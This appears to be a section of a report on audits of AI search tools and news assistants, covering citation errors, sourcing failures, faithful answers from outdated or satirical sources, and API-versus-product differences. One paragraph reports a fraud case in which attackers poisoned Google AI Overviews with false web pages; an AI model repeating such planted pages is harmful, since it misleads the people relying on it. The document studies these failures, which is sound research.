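The best-known audits of news answers tested products as they were in 2025. In February, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools, and in March it published the results in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The testers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They graded the 1,600 responses by hand on whether the article, publisher and link were correct.

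The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave both more correct answers and more wrong answers than the free ones, because they declined less often.

The testers chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the source article among its first three results. Even so, a wrong answer doesn't show that a tool's retriever was bad, because the tool might not have searched for the excerpt, or might have found the article and named another one.

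Many publishers post instructions that forbid particular AI companies to collect their pages. These instructions gave the testers one clue about what each retriever could reach, but the tools' successes and failures did not match them. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles that it should not have had access to. Gemini got only one answer completely right, although ten of the 20 publishers allowed its crawler. A tool can also find a blocked publisher's article through a copy on another site. ChatGPT, whose crawler was blocked by *USA Today*, cited a Yahoo News copy of one of the newspaper's articles.

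Broken links are easier to attribute. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages. It often identified the right article but gave a nonexistent address for it, so in those cases the failure occurred when it wrote the link.

In the larger news audit, EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), public broadcasters tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In late May and early June 2025, 22 members of the European Broadcasting Union and partner organizations in 18 countries asked the assistants 30 common news questions. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers. The German broadcaster DW reports that the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

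| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Significant accuracy problems were less common than sourcing problems, at 20% of all answers. Sourcing problems included missing links as well as pages that did not support the claim, so Gemini's 72% rate of sourcing problems is not a rate of false answers. The testers also told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most users don't do. This instruction may have led the assistants to credit that broadcaster with claims from elsewhere.

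The assistants seemed to be improving. The share of BBC-graded answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37%. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures, and the assistants had changed considerably by then.

A journalist can sometimes work out which source an assistant used. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini answered with quotations that it credited to a Radio France programme, but its link led to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The evaluator recognized the programme as satire and compared the quotations with its transcript. One quotation matched except for a few words, so Gemini had very probably drawn on the segment's text even though it linked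 to something else. The segment was also a bad source for a serious question, because it was a comedy sketch.

In this case the wording was better evidence of the source than the citation. The method works only when an answer repeats distinctive phrases, since many pages can contain the same date or name. It also doesn't show whether the model retrieved the text or learned it in training.

### Faithful answers from bad sources

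Support checks can't detect failures like the satire example, because the answer may follow its source closely. Old decisions cause a similar problem in legal research. When Magesh and colleagues asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real case that had not itself been overturned and that described *Casey* as it stood at the time. The reader described the page accurately, but a lawyer who relied on its answer would have been wrong. Text matching gives a retriever little basis for ranking the newer decision higher, because both decisions discuss the same legal question in similar words.

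Attackers can also poison a system's answers by putting false pages online for its search to find and repeat. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI case against an Oregon man who allegedly posed as an American football player and, with a partner, took $1.3 million from dozens of women. According to the FBI, poisoned AI Overviews helped make the story convincing. This kind of attack is more effective when the reader is more faithful to the pages it retrieves.

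State propaganda is a harder test, because many pages may repeat the same falsehood. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published a test of six chatbots and four search engines, using 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots caught this falsehood (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Over the whole test, the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

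All these products draw on the same public web, so the existence of false pages can't explain why the summaries did worse than the chatbots. The chatbots may have retrieved better pages or rejected bad ones more often. Thirty questions are too few to rank the products precisely.

A month later, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots using material from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). This is evidence about which sources the products select, but doesn't by itself show that their answers are false, since a chatbot can cite such an outlet to report what the Russian government claims.

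In a design closer to an experiment, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published its checks of them. Several models gave misinformation both times.

Publishing a fact-check adds a document to the web, one of the few changes an outsider can make to the collection a chatbot searches. A chatbot that repeats a false claim before the fact-check is published may have found only false pages, in which case the collection is at fault. Once a page with the correct information exists, three explanations remain: the chatbot did not search, its retriever missed the fact-check (perhaps because its index was out of date), or the reader received the fact-check and still repeated the claim.

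If a chatbot corrected its answer only after publication, that would be good evidence that retrieval had supplied the correction, but not proof, because other outlets may have debunked the claim in the meantime or the company may have updated the model. The tester would also have to ask each question several times, both before and after publication.

### When the programming interface gives different citations

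Audits need many answers, and the easiest way to collect them is to have a program send questions to the model through the company's programming interface (API). But the API may not search in the same way as the product. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports on a test of whether OpenAI's API or Google's results could stand in for ChatGPT's citations. Both matched the websites ChatGPT cited more often than they matched the exact pages.

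For a study of which publishers ChatGPT favours, it may be enough that the API and the product draw on the same websites. A study of whether sources support claims needs the pages to match too, since one page on a news site may confirm a claim that another doesn't mention. An API audit could therefore find many unsupported claims in a product whose users see few, or the reverse. It could also attribute an error to the reader for misreading a page that the product would never have retrieved.

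The main audits in this section mostly avoided this problem. Magesh and colleagues pasted their questions into the legal products by hand and used an API only for GPT-4, which they wanted to test without search. Xu and colleagues controlled a real browser to type each query into Google. Agnoli and colleagues used SerpAPI, a commercial service that returns the contents of Google's results pages.

The same product can also give different answers to the same query. TechSpot notes that Google sometimes generates different overviews when someone repeats a search seconds later. The Tow Center ran each excerpt only once per tool. Random variation has little effect on the overall error rate across its 1,600 queries, but it can greatly affect a single striking example. To trace one error, a tester has to save the answer and the cited pages at the same time, because a second run may retrieve different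 pages and produce a different answer.
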